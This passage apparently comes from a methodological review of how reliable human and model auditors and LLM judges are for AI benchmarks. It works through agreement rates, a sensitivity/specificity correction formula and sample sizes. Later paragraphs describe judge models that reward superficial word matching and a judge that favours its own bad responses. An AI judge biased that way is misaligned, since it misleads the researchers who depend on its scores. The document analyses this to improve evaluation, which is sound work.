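The three human auditors in Saxena and colleagues' study faulted questions more often than the models did. They faulted 15.7%, which corresponds to 20 of 127 questions, with a Wilson interval of about 10% to 23%. GPT-5.4 faulted 2.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 faulted 10.5%. The comparison is loose because GPT-5.4's figure covers all 1,300 questions and Claude's does not match any whole number out of 127.

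On the 127 questions, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority 88.2% of the time and Claude 84.3%. Calling every question a genuine model error would also have given 84.3% agreement, so by this measure Claude's audit was no better than no audit. Claude did find some of the faulty questions, so it must have wrongly flagged about as many sound ones. GPT-5.4's slightly higher agreement means it must have found at least five of the 20 faulty questions.

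The human majority may be wrong about some of the 20, and many of the 20 came from tests with debatable reference answers. But the auditors also wrote a paper arguing that larger models really do fail on these questions. Any bias from that would have led them to find fewer faulty items, so their higher figure is fairly credible.

Tian and colleagues found that people judged 96.78% of the labels on GPT-5's claims correct, while GPT judged 95.85% correct when given back claims and labels from 2,000 examples. These were different samples, so the similar percentages do not show that people and GPT would have rejected the same labels. Even on the same sample, two auditors who each reject 4% of the labels could reject entirely different ones and still agree on 92%.

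The claims were also easy to check. GPT-5 had to write short statements that anyone could verify from the picture, such as that a bus sits on a black trailer, and a filter limited the number of claims about counting, where a model's labels may be least reliable. Baiamonte and colleagues found numerical errors in about 40% of their VLM's answers to counting questions. People corrected these answers by hand, and the team left them out of its quality audit, so the acceptance rates of 77–93% cover only the other answers.

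Two models can both approve faulty items when the material is harder. For *Diagram-MMU* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash wrote questions and answers about scientific diagrams, and an item went forward only if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both approved it. Thirteen graduate students then reviewed every item and checked one another's work. Judging by the published totals, this review removed 342 of 7,488 questions, or 4.6%. It removed 13.9% of the questions about circuit diagrams and 1.2% of those about graphs and networks. The students could also correct items, so they probably found more faults than these figures show.

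Human annotators can also identify how a judge goes wrong. Choi and colleagues used GPT-5-Mini to mark responses against checklists, and four annotators rated its verdicts on 250 responses. One complained of "superficial word matching", and others said it gave credit for vague or incomplete explanations. The marking prompt may have encouraged this, because it required a direct quotation from the response for each point awarded. The judge could find such a quotation in a response that named the right object but explained nothing.

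Choi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 for this check and take it as a sign that the judge is reliable. Correlation is a poor test for leniency, since a judge that added the same amount to every human score would still have a correlation of 1 with people. The sample also contained 50 responses from each fifth of the scoring range, and spreading the scores evenly in this way tends to raise the correlation above what a random sample would give. Comparing the judge with other models might not reveal the fault either. Four model judges correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but all four may reward matching words.

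### Correcting a judge's scores

If people label some of the responses, a researcher can estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust its scores. Let sensitivity, s, be the share of good responses that the judge passes, and specificity, c, the share of bad responses that it fails. If a model's true accuracy is a, the judge will pass a share

q = sa + (1 − c)(1 − a)

of its responses. Solving for a gives

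a = (q + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose people label 200 responses as good and 200 as bad. The judge passes 190 of the good ones, so s is 0.95, and fails 160 of the bad ones, so c is 0.80. If it passes 65% of a model's responses on the full benchmark, the corrected accuracy is (0.65 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45/0.75, or 60%, which means the judge's leniency added five points.

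The correction makes the score less precise because s and c are estimates. On a benchmark of 2,000 items, the uncorrected score of 65% has a margin of error of about ±2 points, while the corrected score of 60% has a margin of nearly ±5. Dividing by s + c − 1 magnifies every error, so the correction can't produce a useful score when the judge is only slightly better than guessing. With s = 0.60 and c = 0.55, the divisor is 0.15, and a two-point error in q becomes a 13-point error in a.

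The labelled sample must include responses the judge passed as well as ones it failed. The VC-IFDPO check covered only violations the judge had reported, so it cannot be used to estimate s or c. The sample must also resemble the data whose estimate is being corrected. Guo's corrected estimate for ImageNet-A was far too low because the judges' error rates had been measured on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

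Judge self-preference causes a worse failure. Suppose that models A and B are both right 60% of the time and that A is the judge. It passes 95% of good responses from either model, but it fails only 70% of its own bad responses and 90% of B's. A scores 69% and B scores 61%. A researcher who pools the two models' responses would estimate a specificity of 0.80 and correct the scores to 65.3% and 54.7%. The correction widens the gap from eight points to almost 11, although the two models are equally accurate.

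To detect a difference like this, the researcher has to estimate specificity separately for each model. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a specificity of 70% from one of 90%, the researcher needs about 62 bad responses per model, or about 155 responses per model if 40% are bad. Lai and Huang broke down their audit by model, with about 120 verdicts for each, and the auditor accepted at least 99% of the verdicts for every model. But the auditor could see the judge's labels, and Lai and Huang do not rule out that GPT-4o mini favoured GPT-5.1.

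A simpler correction is to have people mark a random sample of each model's responses and subtract the average amount by which the judge overscores that model. If the judge passes 138 of 200 responses from A and people pass 120, A's score falls from 69% to 60%. If the judge passes 122 of 200 from B and people again pass 120, B's score falls from 61% to 60%. A's corrected score has a margin of error of about five points either way, compared with about seven from the 200 human labels alone. When a judge is this unreliable, thousands of its verdicts add little precision to a few hundred human labels.
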